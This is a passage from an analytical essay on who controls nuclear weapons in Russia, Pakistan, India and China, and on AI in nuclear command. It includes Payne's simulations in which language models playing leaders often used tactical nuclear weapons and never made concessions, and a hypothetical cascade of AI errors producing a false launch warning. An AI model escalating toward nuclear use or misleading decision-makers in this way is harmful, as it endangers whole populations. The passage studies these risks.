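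The codes and voting rules are much less certain. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* acknowledges that almost no information on the command system is public and that its own account relies mainly on Blair's earlier work, so it does not independently confirm his. Both describe the system as it was in the 1990s. In December 2014 the armed forces moved their headquarters functions to a new national command centre with its own section for nuclear forces, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*.

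If an attack killed Russia's leaders before they could respond, a backup system called Perimeter could still transmit the launch order. It can do so only if the commander-in-chief has authorised retaliation in advance, the equipment confirms that contact with him is lost, and sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on Russian soil. A command post can then launch rockets that fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order and the codes. Missiles in silos could respond without any action by their crews. The original design would have launched the rockets automatically unless someone stopped the process in time, but by all indications the Soviet Union never deployed that version, because its planners feared that nobody would be able to stop it. Officers in a surviving command post therefore still have to act, much like the American commanders to whom Eisenhower gave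 advance permission. Perimeter makes it safer for a president to wait when a warning is doubtful, since retaliation no longer depends on his survival, but it may also give a few officers in a bunker everything they need to launch.

### The coup of August 1991

The Soviet designers had prepared for a leader's death, but in August 1991 hardliners put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest. He was on holiday at Foros in Crimea, two days before he was due to sign a treaty giving the Soviet republics more power, and they wanted to stop him. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, they cut his communications. The three General Staff officers on duty with his nuclear briefcase, in a guesthouse about 100 metres from where he was staying, lost contact with both him and Moscow.

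Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translated the testimony these officers later gave to prosecutors. Their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, asked what was happening. General Valentin Varennikov, head of the ground forces and one of the plotters, told him that the lines were supposed to be off, that this would last 24 hours and that the president knew. A KGB general told Kirillov to mind his own business and keep working.

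Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division in Moscow that connected the president to the nuclear forces. He learned of the failure soon after five, asked someone to look into it and went home as usual, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rockslide had damaged the cable. Boldyrev had already heard about the coup on the radio and drew his own conclusions. A superior then ordered him to bring the president's equipment and its crew back to Moscow. They flew back that evening in Gorbachev's plane, with the briefcase's memory erased.

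None of these officers is known to have refused an order. Tsypkin concludes that the weakness was political rather than technical. The KGB controlled the president's telephones, and officers who had grown up fearing the secret police let it cut off their commander-in-chief.

The plotters named Vice President Gennady Yanaev acting president, but there is no evidence that he received a briefcase. Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov, one of the plotters, and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, already had theirs. Tsypkin writes that operators in Moscow switched these two off once Gorbachev's had gone, but Blair writes that Yazov and Moiseyev had the power to launch nuclear weapons for three days.

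Both could be right if the General Staff did not need the briefcases. Boldyrev testified that losing the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. But Yuri Maslyukov, who had overseen the Soviet arms industry, said the General Staff could retaliate without the president, and the chief prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, concluded that the top generals of the army and the KGB had been in control. On the balance of this evidence, the plotters cut the president out of the system, but the country could still use its nuclear weapons.

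Senior commanders later said that they had kept the weapons away from the plotters. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had made all three briefcases useless by changing the codes and had locked the politicians out of the system. Other accounts, which Tsypkin attributes to well-informed sources, say that the heads of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed to stop the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces. A week after the coup, the Chicago Tribune reported, in an article reproduced on the blog Vukutu, that American intelligence had overheard General Yuri Maksimov, the head of the rocket forces, ordering his mobile missiles back to their bases. Blair told the newspaper that this order defied the coup, because missiles in their garages were less ready to fire.

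The missile order is the best supported of these claims, because it reached the press within days and did not come from Maksimov. The others need more caution, because after the coup failed the new defence minister dismissed nine deputy ministers and ten commanders of military districts or fleets, which gave every surviving general a reason to say he had opposed it. Even Moiseyev's position is unclear. Tsypkin calls him a supporter of the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991), which had also reported this, said in a correction a day later that it had not been established.

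The new minister was General Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who had led the air force during the coup. In testimony published as *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996), he said he had told Yazov in private that the army was doing something wrong. He added that he would never have got out of the building if Yazov had been fully committed to the plot. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) finds that most commanders were reluctant but not mutinous, and that the crowds around the Russian parliament did more than any military defection to deter Yazov from ordering an assault.

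Nobody has shown that the plotters considered using nuclear weapons, so the pact, if there was one, may not have prevented anything. The commanders probably lowered the danger by keeping an unstable junta away from the command system. But Moiseyev's boast is not very reassuring, because a general who can lock out a usurper can also lock out a lawful president.

Senator Sam Nunn flew to Moscow and on 2 September asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the weapons during those three days. "Absolutely," Gorbachev said. According to the National Security Archive (2021), the answer did not reassure Nunn, who went on to help create the American programme that paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, was less worried, and later wrote that he had seen a benefit in several republics sharing control of the long-range weapons because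 it might reduce the size of any attack on the United States.

Boris Yeltsin, who succeeded Gorbachev, split up the KGB. Putin later reunited parts of it, but kept the agencies that run the president's bodyguards, telephones and bunkers separate and answerable to himself. These reforms make it harder to isolate a president, but they don't affect the codes that the General Staff holds. Tsypkin knew of no change to the nuclear command system.

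### Pakistan's National Command Authority

Pakistan's officers control its nuclear weapons more openly. General Pervez Musharraf, who had seized power in a coup, set up the National Command Authority in 2000 to decide on nuclear policy and use. Its members are senior ministers and the heads of the armed services. The president chaired it at first, and the prime minister took over in 2010, as Wellerstein recounts.

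Pakistan's National Command Authority depends on its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, which officers lead and largely staff. The division drafts nuclear plans, manages and guards the stored weapons, and screens the people who work with them. The army, air force and navy would deliver the weapons. A prime minister therefore relies on one military organisation for plans, information and custody of the weapons, and no civilian agency can check what it says.

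Outsiders cannot easily tell how the authority works in practice. On 10 May 2025, during four days of fighting with India, Pakistan's military was the first to tell the public that the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority. The defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place. The announcement may have been a warning to India, or the meeting may have been planned and then dropped.

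Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment, in November 2025, gave the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, much more power by also making him chief of the defence forces, with authority over all three services. It also abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, as Dawn's *How does the 27th Constitutional Amendment Bill change the military leadership structure?* explains. The chairman had been a senior officer, separate from the army chief, with a say in nuclear affairs.

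The amendment created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command. Under Article 243 of *The Constitution of Pakistan*, the prime minister appoints the commander from the army, on the recommendation of the chief of the defence forces. Air force and navy officers are ineligible, even though Pakistan has nuclear-capable aircraft and has tested a cruise missile for submarines. According to The Express Tribune, the prime minister can reappoint the commander for another three years, again on the chief's recommendation, and nobody can challenge the appointment in court.

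General Syed Aamer Raza became the first commander of the National Strategic Command in July 2026, when the prime minister promoted him to four-star rank (The Express Tribune, *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank*, 2026). On 27 July he called on Field Marshal Asim Munir at army headquarters (Radio Pakistan, *Commander National Strategic Command calls on Field Marshal Asim Munir in Rawalpindi*, 2026). The constitutional clause on his post covers only his appointment and pay, not how he shares the work with the Strategic Plans Division. The cabinet approved a draft Defence Forces Act on 20 August, according to Daily Pakistan's *Defence Forces Act 2026 Draft gets Cabinet Nod* (2026). Rickenstorf (2026) reported in *Munir Consolidates Control Through Pakistan's New Defence Laws* that by the end of the month new laws had strengthened Munir's authority over the services and the strategic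 command.

### Does military control make Pakistan's weapons safer?

The main argument for military control is security. Pakistan has had coups, assassinations, insurgency and frequent changes of prime minister, yet no nuclear weapon is known to have gone missing. The Strategic Plans Division kept the same director, General Khalid Kidwai, for more than a decade through several changes of government. He built a guard force of many thousands and a system for vetting scientists. An organisation with institutional memory and its own troops is better placed to do this than a ministry whose head may last a year. A single chain of command could also reduce confusion in a crisis, as General Nichols argued in 1948 when he sought custody of the American bomb.

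However, the metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who had run Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until his network came to light in 2003 and 2004. Either the army did not notice the sales for years or, as Khan at times claimed, it knew about them. The division's defenders say it tightened its controls because of the scandal.

Guarding nuclear weapons well does not improve decisions about using them. In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif later said that Musharraf, then the army chief, had not properly told him about the operation. Bruce Riedel, an American official at Sharif's meeting with President Clinton that July, recalled that Sharif seemed taken aback when Clinton asked whether he knew his military was preparing nuclear missiles. Pakistani officials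 have denied any such preparation. Even if the denials are true, the army had brought two nuclear powers into combat with little civilian scrutiny.

The 2025 amendment makes such scrutiny harder. A field marshal now keeps his rank for life. Parliament can remove him from office only by the procedure for impeaching a president, which takes two-thirds of both houses together, whereas a simple majority of the lower house can bring down a prime minister. According to JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025), officers of Munir's rank also have lifetime immunity from prosecution. A prime minister who came to distrust Munir's advice on nuclear weapons could not dismiss him alone, the way Truman dismissed MacArthur.

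JURIST also describes the amendment as formalising the army's existing dominance, so the immediate effect on nuclear decisions may be small. Critics worry more about the longer-term effect. Wellerstein cites Salma Shaheen's finding that new nuclear states often begin with unclear military control and move towards centralised civilian control. Pakistan took a step towards civilian control in 2010, at least on paper, but has now moved back. Its weapons are probably no easier to steal than before, but a rash decision by one officer would meet less resistance.

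### India's civilians and their warheads

In India, by contrast, only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, can authorise nuclear use, under rules the government published in January 2003. An Executive Council led by the national security adviser, usually a retired diplomat or police officer, advises the Political Council and carries out its decision. Strategic Forces Command, a military headquarters, manages the missiles and would fire them. India also promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a biological or chemical attack.

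For decades civilians also had physical control of India's nuclear warheads. The atomic energy department reportedly held the nuclear cores, the defence research organisation held the rest of the warhead, and the armed forces had the aircraft and missiles. An officer could not have used a weapon until both civilian agencies had handed over their parts. The United States had a similar arrangement in the late 1940s, when a civilian commission kept the bombs.

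This kept the risk of an unauthorised launch very low, but it also kept officers ignorant. The political scientist Gaurav Kampani found that secrecy shut the armed forces out of most nuclear planning until the late 1990s, so India had bombs for years before it had reliable procedures for delivering them. General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, a former army chief, complained about this in a 1993 novel in which Indian leaders stumble unprepared into a nuclear war with Pakistan. Even with civilian custody, a government that has not rehearsed with its officers may improvise badly in a crisis.

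India has since brought officers closer to the weapons. In November 2018 it announced the first deterrent patrol of INS Arihant, a submarine built to carry nuclear missiles. A submarine on patrol must carry complete weapons, because nobody can deliver a warhead to it at sea. The army's newer long-range missiles travel in sealed canisters, which make it practical to store them with their warheads attached. Since 2020 a chief of defence staff, India's most senior officer, has advised the Nuclear Command Authority.

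Outsiders do not know how many warheads India keeps mounted on missiles in peacetime. The political scientist Vipin Narang argued in 2013 that India's weapons were already more ready for use than official accounts suggested, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has more recently judged that India may be fitting some warheads to launchers. The government also has not explained which codes a submarine crew would need, or which locks it would have to open, before it could fire.

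In March 2022, an Indian unit accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance, and it landed in Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. India blamed officers for departing from procedure and dismissed three. Nuclear weapons have stricter controls, but keeping warheads separate from missiles had protected India even if those controls failed. The change to keeping them together makes retaliation more certain and an accident more dangerous, but civilians still decide whether to use the weapons.

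### China's party and its missing generals

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, whose Central Military Commission commands them. Xi Jinping leads the party and chairs the commission. The commission's other members are officers, and its rules give the chairman the final say, so they can advise Xi but not outvote him. Wellerstein reports that nuclear use is believed to require the agreement of the heads of two committees. Xi heads both, which makes the second approval meaningless. Wellerstein concludes that one person should not hold two roles meant to check each other.

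China's Rocket Force holds the land-based missiles, and the navy and air force have smaller nuclear roles. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads a few years ago to roughly 600, and that American defence officials expect nearly 1,000 by 2030. China traditionally kept most of its warheads in central storage, away from the missiles, which gave its leaders time to decide and made a rogue launch unlikely. But in December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and was working towards launching on warning of an attack. Under that policy, Xi would have only minutes to decide and would depend far more on what his officers told him.

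Those officers have been losing their posts since 2023. The purge has included all four men who commanded the Rocket Force from its creation at the end of 2015 until 2025, along with two former defence ministers. In October 2025 the party expelled General He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice chairmen. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice chairman, General Zhang Youxia, and of General Liu Zhenli, the head of the Joint Staff Department. Of the seven men on the commission in 2022, only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who ran its anti-corruption work, remained.

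The official charge was serious violation of discipline and law, and the military's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the chairman's authority. The Wall Street Journal reported an allegation that Zhang had passed nuclear secrets to the United States, which the ministry's announcement did not mention. Corruption, disloyalty and rivalry could all have played a part, but outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

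Losing Zhang and Liu probably made Xi's military advice worse. Both had fought in the border conflict with Vietnam, which few serving Chinese officers had done. Zhang had also known Xi for decades and may have been one of the few generals who could give him bad news. Their successors have seen what happened to them and will have reason to tell Xi what he wants to hear about a war over Taiwan or the state of his missiles. Liu's department also matters for communication with Washington, because General Milley telephoned its then head in 2020 and 2021.

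The purge could also make Xi more cautious. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported an American intelligence assessment that corruption had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel and some silo lids unable to open properly. If Xi doubts his weapons, he has a reason to avoid war. But during a crisis the same doubts could make him fear losing the whole force to a first strike and launch on an uncertain warning. The worst case would be if the problems remained but Xi believed they were fixed because nobody dared to tell him otherwise.

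### The four systems compared

| | Who may order use | Who holds the weapons | Who advises | How sure outsiders can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president; a first strike may also need the defence minister | The armed services and a defence ministry directorate; the General Staff has the codes | The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | Fairly sure about the briefcases, unsure about the voting rules |
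| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, under the prime minister | The Strategic Plans Division and the services | Munir, the other service chiefs, the Strategic Plans Division and senior ministers | Sure about the new posts, unsure who would really decide |
| India | The Political Council, under the prime minister | Civilian agencies and, increasingly, the armed forces | The national security adviser and the chief of defence staff | Sure about the formal authority, unsure how many warheads are on missiles |
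| China | Xi, as party leader and commission chairman | Mainly the Rocket Force, with smaller navy and air force roles | The Central Military Commission, down to one officer in January 2026 | Sure of Xi's dominance, unsure about procedures and the advice he hears |

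## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

A leader with minutes to decide on a nuclear launch relies on what officers report about the enemy, and those officers increasingly rely on software. Several governments have promised that a person will make the final decision, but they have promised much less about the information that person will receive.

### Where AI can enter

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising it, which in American doctrine includes procedures and people as well as equipment. The president's decision is only one of NC2's five functions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the others as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation and directing the forces after a decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired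 Air Force lieutenant general, set up the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, which analyses intelligence, and was later the first director of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

AI can enter this system, or influence it from outside, at several points:

- Sensors and warning. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. Newer AI could improve how they process, verify and present the data, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*.
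- Intelligence analysis. The Pentagon has used AI to help analyse intelligence and plan operations in Iran, as Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*.
- Option planning. A program could suggest which targets matter least to the president's aim, or which ones earlier strikes have probably destroyed. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, gives these examples in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.
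- Communications. Scharre and Depp mention work on using AI to protect NC3 from cyber attack.
- Conventional systems. The Pentagon has a plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services, with AI sorting the data. One of its five priorities is to bring NC3 into the same network, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

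Accounts conflict on how far AI has been integrated into nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes simpler forms of AI as already in use in early-warning sensors. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as under way without the necessary safeguards. Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as AI, since a program that sorts sensor signals has little in common with a language model that drafts a briefing.

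Scharre and Depp write that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. This is only partly reassuring, because ordinary planning and intelligence also shape what a president hears in a nuclear crisis.

### The promises that a person will decide

The American promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control came from civilians. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who was then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that when he proposed such a promise, Pentagon staff found it odd that anyone would need one. He thinks it was included in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had bigger things to argue about. Nobody in the military was asking for a machine that could launch weapons,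 so officers gave up very little by accepting the promise.

| Text | What it promises | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | That a person will take part in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use | Which actions are critical, and what the person must be able to check |
| American, British and French paper for the United Nations, 2022 | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | AI, which it does not mention |
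| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, intelligence, planning, and any way to check compliance |
| American defence act for 2025 | As a statement of policy, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the need for human action to carry out the president's decisions | The software that informs the president; it also contains no ban and no penalty |

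The 2022 American promise to keep a human in the loop is the broadest of these because the word "informing" extends it to warning and intelligence. But an officer who reads out a summary written by a program counts as a human in the loop, even if the officer could not spot a mistake in it. The promise is also only policy, so a later president could drop it without a vote in Congress. Senator Markey and Representative Lieu tried to go further in 2023 with a bill to bar federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

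Vaddi considers it a success that the United States and China published the same sentence after the 2024 meeting, but he would not call it an agreement. Shanahan points out that a draft of the State Department's declaration on responsible military AI also contained a nuclear promise, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that governments have found it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

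Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are party to neither the 2022 paper nor the Biden–Xi statement. Russia also has Perimeter, a system that could fire silo missiles without their crews. At the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence summit in Singapore, senior military officials from Pakistan, China and the Netherlands warned that AI was leaving people too little time to evaluate a situation, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*.

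The promises are also vague about what happens after a president's decision. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and hit the targets without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works this way, and he is thinking decades ahead. The 2022 promise might rule out such an attack because it covers "executing" a decision, but the Biden–Xi statement would not.

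### What Strategic Command wants from AI

Strategic Command's leaders accept that people must make the decisions, but want AI to help with almost everything else. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command until late 2025, told a conference in 2024 that the command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to the Federation of American Scientists. He hoped that AI would improve decisions, integrate nuclear and conventional operations, and speed up data-sharing with allies. He also called for research into failures that might spread from one system to another.

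In March 2025 Cotton told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping it "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said in August 2026 that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly, for purposes from sensing to command and control, would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He wanted the armed forces to turn demonstrations into tools that "a commander refuses to deploy without". He also said AI should preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation.

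Those aims are hard to combine. A commander who will not deploy without a tool is unlikely to ignore it in a crisis, and faster decisions leave less time to question it. Neither man explained in these remarks how an officer would know when to overrule the software.

### Shanahan's warning

Shanahan supports the rule that people must decide on nuclear use, but he thinks the attention it gets obscures a larger danger. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argued that the most serious risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions, shapes "what commanders believe to be true" and increasingly acts on people's behalf, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons.

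His 2025 article explains how this could happen. When many AI models feed their outputs to one another, a small error in one can grow as it passes through the rest. People who are stressed and short of time tend to trust machines too much (automation bias), so they may not catch the error. An enemy could also plant errors, for example with faked recordings of a leader. Much of this could happen in conventional or intelligence systems, so the people making a nuclear decision might not know that AI had shaped their view.

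In 2025 Shanahan judged language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since then, but in 2026 he argued that recent progress had made the risks worse, partly because people are more likely to trust better models too much. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, share his concern and add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

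Nobody has observed any of this in a real nuclear crisis, so the argument is a forecast. But it is based on well-known weaknesses of people and software, and does not require the AI to be malicious or unusually capable.

### A false warning in which every promise holds

Suppose the United States is fighting a conventional war against a nuclear-armed enemy.

1. An image-analysis program in a conventional intelligence system labels trucks at an enemy missile base as carrying nuclear warheads. The warheads are conventional.
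2. A language model summarises intercepted radio messages. It has the first program's label as background, so it interprets ambiguous messages as preparations for a nuclear launch.
3. Both reports reach Strategic Command. Officers think that each confirms the other, because nothing in the second report reveals that it depends on the first.
4. A satellite detects a missile launch. The warning crew has just read that a nuclear strike is coming and reports high confidence in an attack, although the flight data alone would have left them unsure.
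5. Planning software ranks a nuclear strike on the remaining launchers first, because they may soon move.
6. The president has about six minutes and chooses the option at the top of the list.

A person took the decision and people handled each report, so both the American promise and the Biden–Xi statement have held.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the hidden link in step 3 matters. Suppose officers initially put the chance that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike at 1 in 1,000. Each report has a 95 per cent chance of appearing if the enemy is preparing a strike, and a 1 per cent chance if it is not, so one report multiplies the odds by 95. Two independent reports would raise the chance to about 90 per cent, but if the second merely repeats the first, the chance is only about 9 per cent. Officers who did not know about the link would therefore be ten times too confident,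 even if they made no mistake in their reasoning.

The false picture would also weaken the legal check General Kehler described to the Senate, because an officer who believed an attack was imminent would have little reason to refuse the order.

Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI, which produces text or images, has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option. In this case, disclosure could have led someone to ask where the second report came from. He also wants military and intelligence leaders to trace how AI in conventional systems might affect nuclear decisions, and to do so now, because there may be no time in a crisis.

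### Could AI buy time instead?

McGuire says that people misstate the case for human control as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be very useful for early warning. Vaddi adds that if software could detect an attack and combine the evidence even a few minutes faster, a president would have more time to consider waiting out the attack instead of firing at once.

Better software could also have prevented the false warning described above. It might have matched the missile's flight to a known conventional type, or traced both reports to one set of images. People and older machines produced the false alarms of the Cold War. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve warning. He also fears the opposite of automation bias, in which people dismiss a machine's correct output because they prefer their own instincts.

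AI is probably more useful for identifying a missile than for judging an enemy's intentions. Countries test missiles often, so engineers have plenty of data on what a launch looks like. But only two nuclear attacks have ever taken place, and only a few crises have come close to another, so nobody can properly train or test a program to recognise that a leader is about to order an attack.

The danger falls if the president gets the minutes that AI saves, but it may rise if commanders use them to strike sooner. Vaddi suggests that conventional weapons that loiter near mobile missile launchers and strike them quickly could let the United States keep fewer nuclear weapons for those targets. But Shanahan says a country that thinks AI can find its mobile launchers or submarines may fear losing them, which gives it a reason to fire first. The New Republic argued in June 2026 that assurances about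 a human in the loop leave out AI used in "left of launch" operations, which try to stop enemy missiles before they take off.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Language models may also come to recommend actions to leaders. To see how they reason about escalation, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers (Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

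On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

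The models were much less likely to choose all-out nuclear war. They reached that level three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, which a rule that simulated accidents raised to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This is the most troubling result for nuclear command, because a president facing incoming missiles has only minutes to decide. It is not conclusive, since Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and could not fully separate their effect from that of other details of those scenarios.

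The rules probably encouraged escalation, because the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. No condition for winning depended on how many people died. A model that did not concede may simply have been playing to win. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested.

No people played the same game in Payne's experiment, so it cannot establish that the models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. The New York Post claimed in a headline that they are, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) accepts that headline as accurate. Payne cites better evidence from a 2024 study, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between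 the United States and China. In another 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested tended to escalate.

Payne's experiment shows that a language model can seem restrained in one test and turn aggressive in another. It does not show how models would behave as advisers, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting them make nuclear decisions. Strategic Command would need to test any planning tool under severe time pressure before relying on its recommendations. AI Frontiers argues that fear of AI launching weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats, a view close to Shanahan's.

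### Who is answerable for the picture?

The president is responsible for a decision to launch, but responsibility for the information behind it is harder to assign. According to the Congressional Research Service, the head of Strategic Command sets operational and planning requirements for the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, so that officer comes closest to being answerable for the information. But the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, companies supply many of the AI models, and some of the information comes from conventional systems that Strategic Command does not run. The first error in the false warning came from one of these conventional systems.

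Someone also has to decide how much evidence a program needs before it raises an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer missed attacks but more false warnings, which is the always/never dilemma again. Engineers and officers could set the threshold without asking a president, as the planners in Omaha did with the damage requirement in 1960. A civilian should approve it, because the choice weighs the risk of missing an attack against the risk of starting a war by mistake.

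Officers will also need protection if they are to question the software. An officer who overrules a correct warning may be blamed for a catastrophe, while one who accepts a false warning can say he relied on the system. The crews who were slow to cancel the Cold War false alarms lost their jobs immediately. Cotton's assurance that humans will remain accountable will mean little if agreeing with the machine is the safest choice for each officer.

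The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for such failures with AI in mind. Such a review could require an officer to certify each program that feeds information into a nuclear decision, and a civilian to accept the program's known weaknesses in writing. Both would then be answerable for the information the president received, though not for what the president did with it. None of the public promises on human control requires either step.

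## Who governs the American military's use of advanced AI

The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve one kind of AI, weapons that choose their own targets, before anyone uses it. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, regulates but does not ban weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a legal commentary on AI in the annual defence act, explains that the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who takes this to mean broad human involvement, not manual control. Under this interpretation, an officer could study an area, decide to send the weapon there, and let it select the targets.

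The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve an autonomous weapon before development starts. Before troops use it, it needs approval again, from the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition. The vice chairman, the only officer among these reviewers, can therefore hold up the weapon's development or use, a formal power that no officer has over a nuclear launch. But in cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewers can ask the deputy defence secretary, a civilian, to waive the review.

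The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, including those that attack only targets an operator has chosen. It also does not cover software that only finds or recommends targets. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine intelligence and help commanders follow a battle. The services' use of it has surged in 2026, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Such a system remains outside the directive even if an officer has only seconds to approve each target on a list.

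No change to the directive appears to have become public in 2026. A defence secretary could rewrite it without a vote in Congress, but would have to brief the defence committees within 30 days. The defence act for 2026 also requires the department to notify the committees within 30 days of granting a waiver and to give its reasons in an unclassified notice. Both notices come after the decision, so troops could be using a weapon before legislators learn that the department waived the review.

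The reviewers will probably come under more pressure. On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to reporting by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). He also announced a study led by Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey. Musk's company sells AI models to the Pentagon, and Luckey's makes autonomous weapons. Like the nuclear target planners whom Admiral Burke distrusted in 1960, the head of a command that exists to run autonomous weapons will have an incentive to ask for more of them.

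### A committee on artificial general intelligence

Congress has also told the Pentagon to prepare for AI more advanced than any existing system, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee for this purpose. The act does not define AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses a definition from IBM, which describes AGI as a hypothetical stage at which an AI can match or exceed people at any cognitive task.

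The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the AI Futures Steering Committee. When the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) passed, these were Stephen Feinberg, an investor, and General Christopher Mahoney, a Marine. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), lists 13 posts on the committee. Officers hold seven of them: the vice chairman, the second-in-command of each of the five services, and the vice chief of the National Guard Bureau. The civilians are the deputy secretary, the chief AI officer, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget.

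The law guarantees committee seats to the people who develop, buy and use AI, but not to the under secretary for policy, who decides what military force is for. This omission is odd because the under secretary must approve every autonomous weapon twice, and Elbridge Colby, who held the post in 2026, was also running the nuclear review. The list also leaves out the combatant commanders, although the committee must study how AI would affect them. The defence secretary can easily fill these gaps by adding members.

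The committee's main duties are:

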